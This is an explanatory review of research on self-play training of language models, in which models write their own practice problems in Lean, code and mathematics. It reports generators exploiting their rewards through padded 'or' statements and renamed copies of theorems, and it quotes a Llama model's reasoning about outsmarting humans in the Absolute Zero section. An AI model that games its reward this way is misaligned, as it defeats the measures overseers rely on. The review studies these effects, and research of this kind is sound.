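If the target isn't essential, difficulty may matter more. In *Question Begets Question*, Bao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write variants of starting problems, or seeds. Results were much better with seeds that Qwen solved at least half the time than with harder ones. A third run mixed both kinds and reached 11.9%, barely better than the harder seeds alone. About three-quarters of its initial seeds were harder ones, so this result mostly confirms that harder seeds worked badly.

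Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, because variants of harder problems more often leave the model with no correct attempts. But all three runs preferred variants that the model solved about half the time, which should have reduced the difference. Errors in GPT-5-mini's answers could also have contributed. After each round, the run with harder seeds kept the problems that Qwen still mostly failed after training on them. These would tend to include problems that GPT-5-mini had answered incorrectly, and the next round would build on them.

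The timing of the practice may also matter. In the successful run, each batch of problems suited the model's ability at the time. Bao and colleagues trained another model on the same 6,000 problems in random order, and it reached 14.4%, about two points below the original run. But the ordered run was no better than the shuffled one after 2,400 of the 3,000 training steps, and led only at the end. The two-point gap is also only about one of the 60 test problems.

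The type of variant made a similar difference. GPT-5-mini had instructions for changing a problem's structure while keeping its main idea. For example, it could change a question about the number of zeros at the end of 100! in base 10 to one about base 12, where the solver must count factors of 2 and 3 instead of just factors of 5. Training on these variants, even in random order, gave better results than training on ordinary "similar problems", which reached 12.1%.

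None of this tests whether an easier problem helps more if it is related to a harder one. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programming problems. A large model, GPT-OSS 120B, started from 1,012 hard problems and wrote a medium and an easy version of each. In one set, the easy problem is to find the smallest angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find such a sector at every point in a network.

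For comparison, the researchers assembled the same number of easy, medium and hard problems that were unrelated to each other but had matching solve rates. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each collection using three schedules. One moved sharply from easy to medium to hard, another did so gradually, and the third mixed all levels throughout.

With the sharp and gradual schedules, the chains helped the model solve more of the medium and hard training problems. On separate tests of programming and mathematics, the differences were marginal, with a modest advantage for the chains under the sharp schedule and no consistent advantage under the others. The unrelated problems were a strong alternative because they covered a wider range, and some probably shared skills by chance. The solve rates also came from GPT-OSS 120B, so problems in the "hard" group may have been far too difficult for the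 much smaller Qwen model.

Difficulty had a clearer effect than chaining. When Sancaktar and colleagues trained on 3,036 problems of a single level, easy problems gave quick early gains, but medium ones gave equal or better results overall and better results on the harder programming tests. Training on hard problems alone was much slower. Variety also helped, as training on 20,000 problems spread over four kinds of programming task gave better results on mathematics tests than training on 20,000 of one kind.

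These results agree with SOAR's, where random MATH problems worked about as well as questions from a specially trained teacher. Related problems may still help more when the aim is to solve one particular problem, as in AlphaProof. In the programming study, the chains helped most on the problems they led up to.

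## Self-Guided Self-Play: a long run in formal theorem proving

SOAR's runs were too short to show where the gains from this kind of training stop, since none promoted an improved student more than four times. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop for much longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They trained a theorem prover for 200 rounds on 3,323 Lean problems, sampled several million proof attempts, and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the ceiling.

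Researchers call this kind of training self-play, because the same model writes problems as the generator and attempts them as the solver. Bailey and colleagues argue that the gains from self-play level off because the generator learns to write problems that earn it reward but teach the solver nothing. To prevent this, their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a guide, another copy of the model that scores each problem for relevance and clarity.

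### STP, the method before it

Two of the researchers had already built a self-play prover, described in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), to get around the shortage of successful proofs to learn from. In one of their tests, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining unproved statements succeeded, but the same model could prove at least 47% of the statements it wrote itself.

STP's generator starts from a statement that the solver has already proved and writes a related one. For example, it wrote (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ when given 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The generator then trains on the new statements that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. As safeguards, Dong and Ma discarded the 20% of these statements with the shortest proofs relative to the statement's length, since a long statement with a short proof is probably padded. They also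 weighted the rest to match the mix of topics among the unproved statements.

After 48 rounds and 241 million generated proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements. The best earlier result was 13.2%. The model also improved on problems outside its training set, though by less. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it proved 65.0% of the miniF2F test set, compared with 53.3% for the model it started from. On ProofNet, a set of college-level problems, the share proved rose only from 21.0% to 23.9%.

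Dong and Ma also checked 20 of the unproved LeanWorkbook statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, for reasons such as a missing assumption. They estimated from this that even a perfect prover would score between 39% and 69%. A plateau on such a collection can therefore come from unprovable statements as well as from the training method.

### One round of SGS

The solver, generator and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that writes complete Lean proofs. A round goes as follows:

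1. For each target problem still unsolved, the generator reads the target and writes one lemma or related theorem that should be easier to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each problem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide compares each practice problem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
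5. The generator trains on its own problems, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward.

The generator's reward for a problem is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the solver's solve rate on the problem. It drops to zero if the solver never succeeds, or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and it gives a redundancy score of 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes R_guide zero. In all other cases,

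R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

so the highest possible score is 8.

Suppose the target is to prove that a² + b² + c² ≥ a + b + c for positive numbers with abc = 1. One proof combines two facts, a + b + c ≥ 3 and 3(a² + b² + c²) ≥ (a + b + c)². The table uses invented solve rates and ratings to show how SGS might score six practice problems. Every problem except the third and fourth keeps the target's assumptions.

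| Practice problem | Solved | R_solve | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c ≥ 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 8 | 7.0 |
| a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ ≥ a + b + c | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 6 | 4.5 |
| n² + n is even for every whole number n | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3(a² + b² + c²) ≥ (a + b + c)² | 8 of 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| a + b + c ≥ 3, or ab = 7, or c > a² + 5 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| a² + b² + c² ≥ a + b + c + 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

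The fourth problem is half of the proof, but the solver can already do it. The fifth includes a useful lemma among irrelevant alternatives, and the guide rejects it. The sixth is false when a, b and c are all 1, so it can't be proved. SGS then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1. If these six were the whole batch, the top three would get 1, 0.64 and 0.29. The third gets a reward even though it is unrelated to the target, because the guide gives up to three points for clarity alone.

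The generator can't earn reward by copying the target, since a solver that fails the target will also fail the copy.

### The problems and the baseline

The targets came from a large collection of mostly competition problems that a program had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues used two existing provers to remove easy problems and any whose negation either one could prove. They took 5,000 of the rest at random and removed the 1,677 that GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, classified as impossible, leaving 3,323.

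For comparison, the researchers trained the solver on the targets alone with three kinds of reinforcement learning, tuning the learning rate for each. The best of the three used the same rule as the SGS solver, training only on correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. Comparing it with SGS therefore tests almost only the effect of the practice problems.

### Estimating the ceiling

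Bailey and colleagues measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once at any point in the run. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the number of generations, used as a proxy for computation. R₀ is the starting solve rate and A is the ceiling. The run makes half of its total gain by C_mid, and B sets how quickly the rest follows. If B is 1, the run reaches 90% of the gain at 9 times C_mid and 99% at 99 times C_mid.

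The fitted ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, about 7% higher than for the best baseline, and SGS passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. SGS also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved.

SGS did not reach the predicted ceiling. The baseline solved the other 1,977 targets, or 59.5%. Even if SGS solved all of those too, its total would be about 2,110, or 63.5%, which is 3.6 points below the ceiling. The formula also assumes that progress levels off somewhere, so a good fit can help estimate the ceiling but can't establish that one exists.

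It is also unclear whether the method limits the solve rate, since some targets may have no proof. At 67.1%, about 1,090 targets would remain unsolved. GPT-5 mini rejected a third of the problems it was given, and it probably missed some impossible ones. A hand check like Dong and Ma's would show how many of the unsolved targets have a proof.

The result on the 1,346 hard problems makes SGS look somewhat better than it is. The baseline scores zero on them because they were chosen as the problems it failed, and a second run of it would probably solve a few by luck. SGS also had 8 million generations, compared with the baseline's 4 million. Still, SGS made steady progress on these problems from the start of the run, which would be surprising if the practice problems didn't help.

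Bailey and colleagues also compared their 7-billion-weight model with DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight version of the same prover. After 6.3 million generations, the small model had solved more of the targets than the large one did with four attempts at each. That is about 1,900 generations per target, including attempts at practice problems, and the small model was training on those targets throughout. The comparison shows that long training on a fixed set of problems can make up for a model's much smaller size on that set, but not that the small model is the better prover overall.

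The large prover is also no longer a hard standard to beat. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general models feedback from Lean but no extra training, much as *Eureka* did, and GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight problems listed as open. SGS is useful as a controlled study of self-play, but there are now much better ways to get a proof.

The main SGS results are all for problems the solver trained on. The proofs are still real, since Lean checked them and the solver never saw a solution. But the results don't show how much the training helped with other problems, where STP's gains were smaller.

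### Taking the method apart

Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with parts of the method removed or changed. These runs show more about why self-play stops than the ceiling does.

| Version | Generator reads the target | Guide | Generator trains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | Yes | No | No | Better than the baseline, worse than the two above |
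| No targets | No | No | Yes | No better than the baseline |
| Different solver training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same ceiling as that solver without practice problems |

Showing the generator the targets made the largest difference. In the version without them, the prompt asked for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. The generator learned to write many difficult but solvable problems, and practising on them didn't help the solver prove more targets than the baseline. This version also lacked the guide, but the version that lacked only the guide did far better, so the missing targets must account for most of the failure.

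SOAR's teacher helped the student without being shown the hard problems, but it was rewarded for the student's progress on them, so they still influenced what it wrote. In this version of SGS, the targets influenced neither the prompt nor the reward, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Other researchers have tried self-play without target problems, with mixed results.

Bailey and colleagues also found that the solver trained on more of a target's practice problems as it came closer to solving that target. They take this as a sign that the practice was useful, but the same pattern would also appear if the practice had no effect. A solver that improves for any reason will start to solve the easier problems related to a target before it solves the target itself.

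### How the generator exploited its reward

Without the guide, the generator's reward depended only on the solve rate. This worked well until about 4 million generations, when the generator began to produce many more solvable problems, nearly all with conclusions of the form "A or B or C". Fewer than 10% of the targets have such conclusions. The generated conclusions also grew to almost ten times the usual length.

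Such statements suit the reward well. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so it is easy to write one that has a proof. The solver still has to choose which part to prove, and in a long statement it will often choose the wrong one. That would give the moderate or low solve rate that earns a reward, even if the mathematics in the true part is trivial. The generator is exploiting the reward, because the solve rate was meant to indicate useful difficulty and these statements are hard in a way that isn't useful.

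The number of solvable practice problems is therefore a poor measure of progress. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show mathematically why it can fail to track progress. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover in the class they consider has nearly the same success rate on both. The generator moves at random from proved theorems to linked ones. If every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it, the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially.

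A solver can meet this standard by proving endless minor variations, such as longer and longer sums, so the result doesn't guarantee that self-play can make meaningful progress forever. Chen and Li therefore suggest counting the theorems within a few steps of something the solver can prove. A solver that has proved a thousand versions of the same fact can score far lower on this measure than one that has proved a thousand varied theorems. SGS measures progress on a fixed list of targets, so proving minor variations can't inflate its results.

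The guide prevented the collapse into "or" statements: the practice problems stayed about as long as the targets and contained about as few of these statements. The guide also raised the solve rate at every point in training, but whether it raised the ceiling is uncertain. The estimated ceiling was only 1.6 points higher with the guide, at 67.1% compared with 65.5%. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and they warn against relying on differences smaller than that. If both ceilings are equally uncertain, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Refitting one run also leaves out the variation between separate training runs, which could be larger.

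The guide is based on the idea that a language model can judge for itself whether a practice problem will be useful. The experiment tests a weaker version of this idea, because people wrote the scoring rules. Those rules assign a high complexity score to conclusions that combine several unrelated alternatives, the same fault the generator showed without the guide. The guide was also trained on 2,048 scored examples from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini. These were meant to teach it the answer format, but they may also have passed on some of that model's judgement.

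A generator trained to earn reward might eventually find a trick that the rules don't mention, though this didn't happen in this run. The guide stayed fixed throughout. Bailey and colleagues expect that it would also need to learn before SGS could solve the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves.

### A fixed generator runs out of useful problems

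The simplest way to keep a generator from learning tricks is to freeze its weights. Bailey and colleagues tried this, training only the solver. The solver did better than the baseline, but worse than it did with a trained generator, even when that generator had no guide.

A frozen generator still writes new problems every round, but their topics and difficulty stay within the same range. As the solver improved, it proved more and more of them in over half of its attempts, and SGS doesn't train on problems that easy. With fewer problems left to train on, the solver eventually learned from little except the targets, as in the baseline.

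AlphaProof also used a fixed generator, but that generator, Gemini, was far more capable than the 7-billion-weight prover. AlphaProof might therefore run out of useful problems much later, or solve its target before that happens.

A frozen generator falls behind the solver, but training the generator over a long run gives it time to learn how to exploit its reward. The exploitation did less damage in this experiment, since the version with a trained generator and no guide still beat the one with a frozen generator. One reason may be that the convoluted problems appeared late, after the solver had learned from millions of attempts at better ones.

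### When the solver loses variety

The solver can also stop the loop from making progress. Bailey and colleagues replaced the solver's training rule with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that had the highest ceiling of several recent methods in an earlier comparison. The full SGS method then reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without practice problems.

The cause was a rapid fall in entropy, which measures how varied the model's outputs are. As entropy falls, the solver tends to write the same proof every time, so it solves a problem either in all eight attempts or in none.

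If a solver has a 30% chance of solving each practice problem, about 94% of the problems will produce a mix of successes and failures in eight attempts. If it instead always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, its average solve rate is the same, but no problem produces a mix. R_solve is then zero for every problem, assuming that the ones it always solves fall within the easiest 30%, so the generator can't learn which problems were better. It stops improving and doesn't supply the practice that might have helped the solver.

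The rule used in the main run kept entropy stable. It excludes problems that the solver already proves more than half the time, so training doesn't keep reinforcing proofs that are already reliable. The practice problems also seem to have helped, because entropy fell gradually when the rule was used on the targets alone. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could still work in self-play with an added reward for variety, or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

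### Another group's runs on the same theorems

Bailey and colleagues released their code and the 3,323 problems, and a second group has since used both. *CompassPlay* (2026) prompts the generator with a theorem the solver has already proved instead of an unsolved target. It also tests a reward like the one in *INFUSER*, which favours practice problems that would move the solver's weights in a useful direction. *CompassPlay* derives that direction from the solver's own proof of the original theorem.

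The generator soon learned to match the directions the easiest way, by returning the original theorem with the names changed. By round 75, 96% of the eligible practice problems were near copies. The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap in wording between the practice problem and the original, so an exact copy gets no reward. Near copies then fell below 0.5%. SGS had avoided this copying because its generator worked from problems the solver couldn't yet prove.

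After 150 rounds, the run with the corrected reward had solved 2,031 targets, and the run with a reward based only on difficulty had solved 2,010. A difference of 21 problems between single runs could easily be luck. *CompassPlay* also reports that the corrected reward reached 2,010 after 93 rounds and so needed 40% less computing time. That difference mostly reflects how flat the curves had become, since the same run solved only 21 more problems in the next 57 rounds.

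Both totals are also close to the 1,977 that the original baseline solved without any practice problems. The two studies used different hardware and schedules, so this is only a rough comparison. But similar totals are what one would expect if practice problems help mainly when they lead towards a target the solver can't yet reach.

### Beyond Lean

Lean makes self-play unusually simple, because the generator only has to write a statement and Lean can check any proof of it. In programming, the generator would also have to supply tests, and for a robot it would need a simulated environment and a way to recognise success. Bailey and colleagues propose extending self-play to such tasks but haven't tried it.

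*GASP* is the closest test in programming of the SGS finding about targets. Its 146 targets were chosen more strictly than the hard problems in SGS. The model had failed each of them in 100 attempts at every saved stage of three separate training runs, and the researchers then removed any that it solved in further training. A generator that worked from these targets improved pass@20 on a separate set of programming problems by 2.5% over self-play without targets. The solver could also solve some of the 146, which none of the comparison methods could. But the overall result was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning on real problems.

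Outside Lean, bad practice problems can make a model worse. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and practise predicting their output. When a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to 71%. Without the filter, accuracy fell to 0.2%, even though the solver's reward still came from running the programs. The practice set had filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displayed a number, so there was often no single right answer to learn.

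Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a tiny artificial language where every program has one definite output. Without the filter, the solver stayed near its starting accuracy. Lean gives similar protection because every proof the solver learns from is valid, even if the theorem is pointless. This may be why the "or" statements in SGS slowed progress without reversing it. Even with the filter, Pu and colleagues found that learning levelled off, which they attribute to the generator's limited ability to come up with new problems.

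*Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to simulated environments where a model must take a series of actions, such as household tasks. The generator first explores the environment and completes a task itself, much as Alice did in the early maze experiments, and records checkpoints as it goes. The solver earns partial credit for each checkpoint it reaches, so it can learn from a task even when it never finishes it. With models of 4 billion weights, this method scored 18.67 points higher than the best competing self-play method on the household tasks and 7.23 points higher on a set of simulated science experiments. Further training on tasks written by people also gave better results after self-play than without it.

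## Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Self-Questioning: training without given problems

LADDER, AlphaProof, SOAR and SGS all practised to solve particular problems. In 2025, three groups trained models without target problems. Their generators can write any problem within a subject, and are rewarded when the problem is neither trivial nor impossible for the solver.

Without a target, the reward measures only difficulty, which is a poor guide to usefulness. If a solver gets half of a set of seven-digit multiplications right and half of a varied set of algebra problems, both sets earn the same reward. In SGS, practice without targets didn't help, but that experiment measured progress on a fixed list of theorems. The 2025 methods aim at general ability in mathematics and programming, and varied practice might help with that even if none of it leads to a particular problem.

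### Absolute Zero: puzzles about programs

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write short Python programs and then answer questions about them. Suppose a program sorts a list and returns the second item, so the input [4, 1, 3] gives the output 3. The method can turn this into three kinds of task:

- **Predict the output.** The solver sees the program and the input, and must answer 3.
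- **Find an input.** The solver sees the program and the output. Any input that produces 3 is correct, including [3, 9, 0].
- **Write the program.** The solver sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs. Its program must also work on the hidden half.

The Python interpreter supplies the correct answers by running the program, so the generator doesn't have to solve its own problem, whereas SOAR's teacher did. The interpreter also checks the solver's attempts. The method accepts a program only if it runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output when run twice.

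The generator's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds. The intrinsic reward in the SOAR experiments has the same formula. To keep the programs varied, each prompt for the first two kinds of task includes some of the generator's earlier programs and an instruction to write something different. Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues report that the model could have started without it.

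They tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
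| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The mathematics gains are striking because the model practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues also report that larger Coder models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. That trend comes entirely from mathematics, since the programming gains don't rise with size. It is also partly due to the starting scores. The 14-billion-weight model began with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion one, which suggests that this score understated its mathematical ability.

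Absolute Zero raised the plain 7-billion-weight model to 55.2 in programming and 38.4 in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained further to follow instructions, has similar scores of 56.3 and 37.0. This is further evidence that much of the gain may have come from teaching the model to use what it had already learned, although two kinds of training can also reach similar scores in different ways.

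Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-weight model beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems, with an overall average of 50.4 against 48.6. But the earlier model that scored 48.6, Open-Reasoner-Zero, had a different starting point. It began from the plain Qwen model and trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. From that same starting model, Absolute Zero reached 46.8, which is below Open-Reasoner-Zero and slightly above a model trained on 8,500 mathematics problems (46.3). This is still a considerable achievement for a method that uses no curated problems.

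During the Llama run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment", report several concerning passages of this kind from Llama, and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. The passage may reflect the generator's reward for writing programs that a model often gets wrong, so it doesn't show that the training gave the model a hostile goal. To find out whether training made such passages more common, researchers would have to count them in the model's reasoning before and after training.

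### R-Zero: voting on the answers

Python can't run a word problem about trains. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a vote, so that the model could practise on mathematics written in ordinary language. They used two separate copies of a model, a generator that they call the challenger and a solver. Each round has three steps:

1. The generator trains for five steps. For each question it writes, the current solver gives ten answers, and the most common one becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|.
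2. The generator writes 8,000 questions. The method keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

The method also subtracts a penalty from the generator's reward if many questions in the same batch have similar wording.

The reward formula is the one Yoshiyama and colleagues later used for programming, except that it uses p, the share of answers that agree, in place of s, the share that are correct. Suppose the right answer to a question is 18, but the solver answers 12 five times, 18 three times and something else twice. The question earns the highest possible reward, and training then makes the solver more likely to answer 12. An ambiguous question can also earn a high reward by splitting the votes, even though it has no right answer to learn.

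Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a lower bound. The distance between the solver's current behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant that controls how varied the answers remain. This bound is largest when p is one half. However, a minimum distance doesn't show how much the solver will learn. The best behaviour is also defined as the one that earns the most reward, and the solver is rewarded for matching the label even when the label is wrong.

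Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, improved its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9 after three rounds. The 8-billion-weight version improved less, from 48.6 to 53.7. Both models also improved on tests of general reasoning, by 4.8 and 2.5 points respectively, although they practised only mathematics.

In a separate analysis of the smaller model, Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the majority-vote labels round by round. They checked the labels against reference answers from GPT-4o and, separately, from Google's Gemini.

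| Round | Mathematics average | Correct labels, by GPT-4o | Correct labels, by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not measured | 42% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The second and third rounds together added about one point, and the fourth lost more than that. The two judges' estimates of label accuracy differ by up to 14 points, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both estimates fall steeply.

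Some of this fall follows from the design. The generator earns more reward for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, which is where a vote among those answers is least reliable. As the solver becomes more consistent on easy problems, the generator has to find others on which the solver's answers still disagree. The filter removes questions with too little agreement, but the solver's answers can agree and still be wrong.

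The questions seem to have become harder as well. The solver from round 1 answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, 53% of those from round 2 and 47% of those from round 3. The untrained model's scores on the same sets did not fall steadily, going from 48% to 52.5% and then to 44%. Each set had 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

Wrong labels alone can't explain when the gains stop. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got worse after round 1, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the model with 4 billion parameters still improved in round 3, when 49% were correct.

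Huang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-weight model on a standard set of mathematics problems with human-checked answers. It averaged 50.6 on the seven benchmarks, less than a point above R-Zero's 49.9. This is a good result for R-Zero, but it also suggests that almost any reasonable mathematics practice brings this model to about 50. Training with R-Zero before the human-checked problems still helped, giving 2.35 points more than the human-checked problems alone.

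### Self-Questioning: starting from a topic

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator little more than a topic. The arithmetic prompt asks for a problem with unpredictable-looking numbers of up to three digits and tells the model not to solve it. The solver, which shares its weights with the generator, makes four attempts. The generator earns a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 otherwise. The solver earns 1 for matching the most common answer.

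For programming problems, the generator also writes five tests, since a vote between long programs would make little sense. The solver's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. This check is weaker than the one in Absolute Zero, because the model has to work out the expected outputs itself and may get them wrong.

Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion weights. They compared the full method with two simpler versions. One rewarded the solver only for formatting its answer correctly, and the other never trained the generator to write better problems.

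| Test | Before | Full method | Format reward only | Generator not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 93.4% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| Codeforces programming | 32.0% | 39.1% | not applicable | 34.3% |

Formatting accounts for only a small part of the gain in multiplication, but for 11 of the 16 points in algebra. Chen and colleagues describe the gains over the format reward as genuine improvements in reasoning, but in algebra that gain is under five points on a 100-question test.

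The trained models' scores are also somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues take each run's best test accuracy during 100 training steps and average it over three runs. This favours the trained models over the untrained one, which had a single score.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a vote can go wrong. At the start, the generator wrote 563 + 247 − 189. By step 20 it wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which they present as a sign of progress. The solver rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answered 235, but the exact answer is 235 9/13. If the other attempts rounded down too, training would have rewarded the mistake.

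Training the generator made surprisingly little difference in several of these experiments. In multiplication, the solver made about nine-tenths of its gain without generator training. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver in Absolute Zero, the plain 7-billion-weight model kept 80% of its overall gain. In R-Zero, questions from an untrained generator produced about two-thirds of the gain for the larger model but only a third for the smaller one. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes a loop that prompts the generator without training it.

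In some cases these generators still adapted to the solver, because they shared its weights. When Chen and colleagues had the model write 6,400 arithmetic problems before training instead of during it, the problems were less varied, despite instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty, and the solver learned less.

### What "zero data" leaves out

All three methods train without a set of human-written problems, which the papers describe as "zero data" or "no external data". But the models had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of human mathematics and code, and the results depend heavily on that pretraining. Absolute Zero raised Llama's overall average by 3.2 points and that of the similar-sized Qwen Coder model by 10.2. Huang and colleagues chose OctoThinker, a version of Llama with additional pretraining, because earlier work had found that reinforcement learning on Llama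 itself gave poor results.

Pretraining also shapes the problems a model writes. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models for 1,000 questions each without giving them any examples, and each model produced a noticeably different mix. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. DeepSeek-V4's questions scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5's scored 11.1, while a pool of 175 existing examples scored 20.0. Without examples, a model therefore writes only a narrow range of the questions it could write, and that range differs between models.

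The prompts contain human choices as well. R-Zero's prompt tells the model to write a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and lists the fields it might come from. Several of the benchmarks are high-school competitions, so the prompt steers practice towards them without quoting their questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had to revise their prompts by hand, especially to get programming tests in a usable format.

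People also chose subjects that suit the checker. Absolute Zero needs programs that always give the same output, and R-Zero needs questions with short answers that a program can compare. People also used benchmarks with known answers to decide whether the training had worked. In R-Zero, no one could have told from the solver's own votes that round 4 made the solver worse.

### Putting outside material back

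A model that writes both the questions and the answers can't easily introduce a fact it doesn't know. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by giving the generator 20,000 documents to read, some about mathematics and some on other subjects that call for reasoning. The generator reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage.

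One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the generator asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later, it invented a planet whose moon is 374,000 km away and produces perfect eclipses, and asked for the distance to its star. The solver has to scale up the moon's distance by the ratio of the diameters:

374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149.7 million km.

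This is a much better question, but it is multiple choice, and the correct option is 149.6 million km, the real distance from the Earth to the Sun. A solver that recognises the number could skip the calculation.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9. When Liu and colleagues ran the earlier methods themselves, R-Zero reached 39.5 and Absolute Zero 40.7. A solver trained on questions from a fixed model with 32 billion weights reached 43.0. SPICE also had the highest average on three other starting models.

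SPICE's lead over R-Zero is less certain than it looks. SPICE averaged 50.6 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0 for R-Zero in Liu and colleagues' rerun, but Huang and colleagues had reported 49.9 for R-Zero with the same starting model. Neither comparison is exact, because the two groups measured some benchmarks differently. The untrained model scored 72.6% on GSM8K in one study and 87.8% in the other.

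Liu and colleagues also tested their own method without documents, which avoids this problem. Performance reached 40.7 without documents and 43.9 with them. The documents therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the gain over the untrained model, and self-play alone for the rest.

The kind of document affected which skills improved. Mathematical documents alone gave averages of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while the other documents alone gave 44.4 and 37.0. The choice of documents is therefore a useful way to steer a generator that has no target problems, but someone has to make that choice.

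In SPICE, Liu and colleagues also compared four reward formulas for the generator, keeping the rest of the method fixed. The table shows the reward each formula gives a question at different solve rates, followed by the trained solver's average score. The "any mixture" reward works like the one in Self-Questioning.

| Reward | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
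| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40.7 |
| Any mixture of right and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 43.6 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 44.9 |

The two rewards that peak at one half did best, which supports aiming for medium difficulty, at least for a solver that learns from eight attempts at each question. The difference between these two is small and could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

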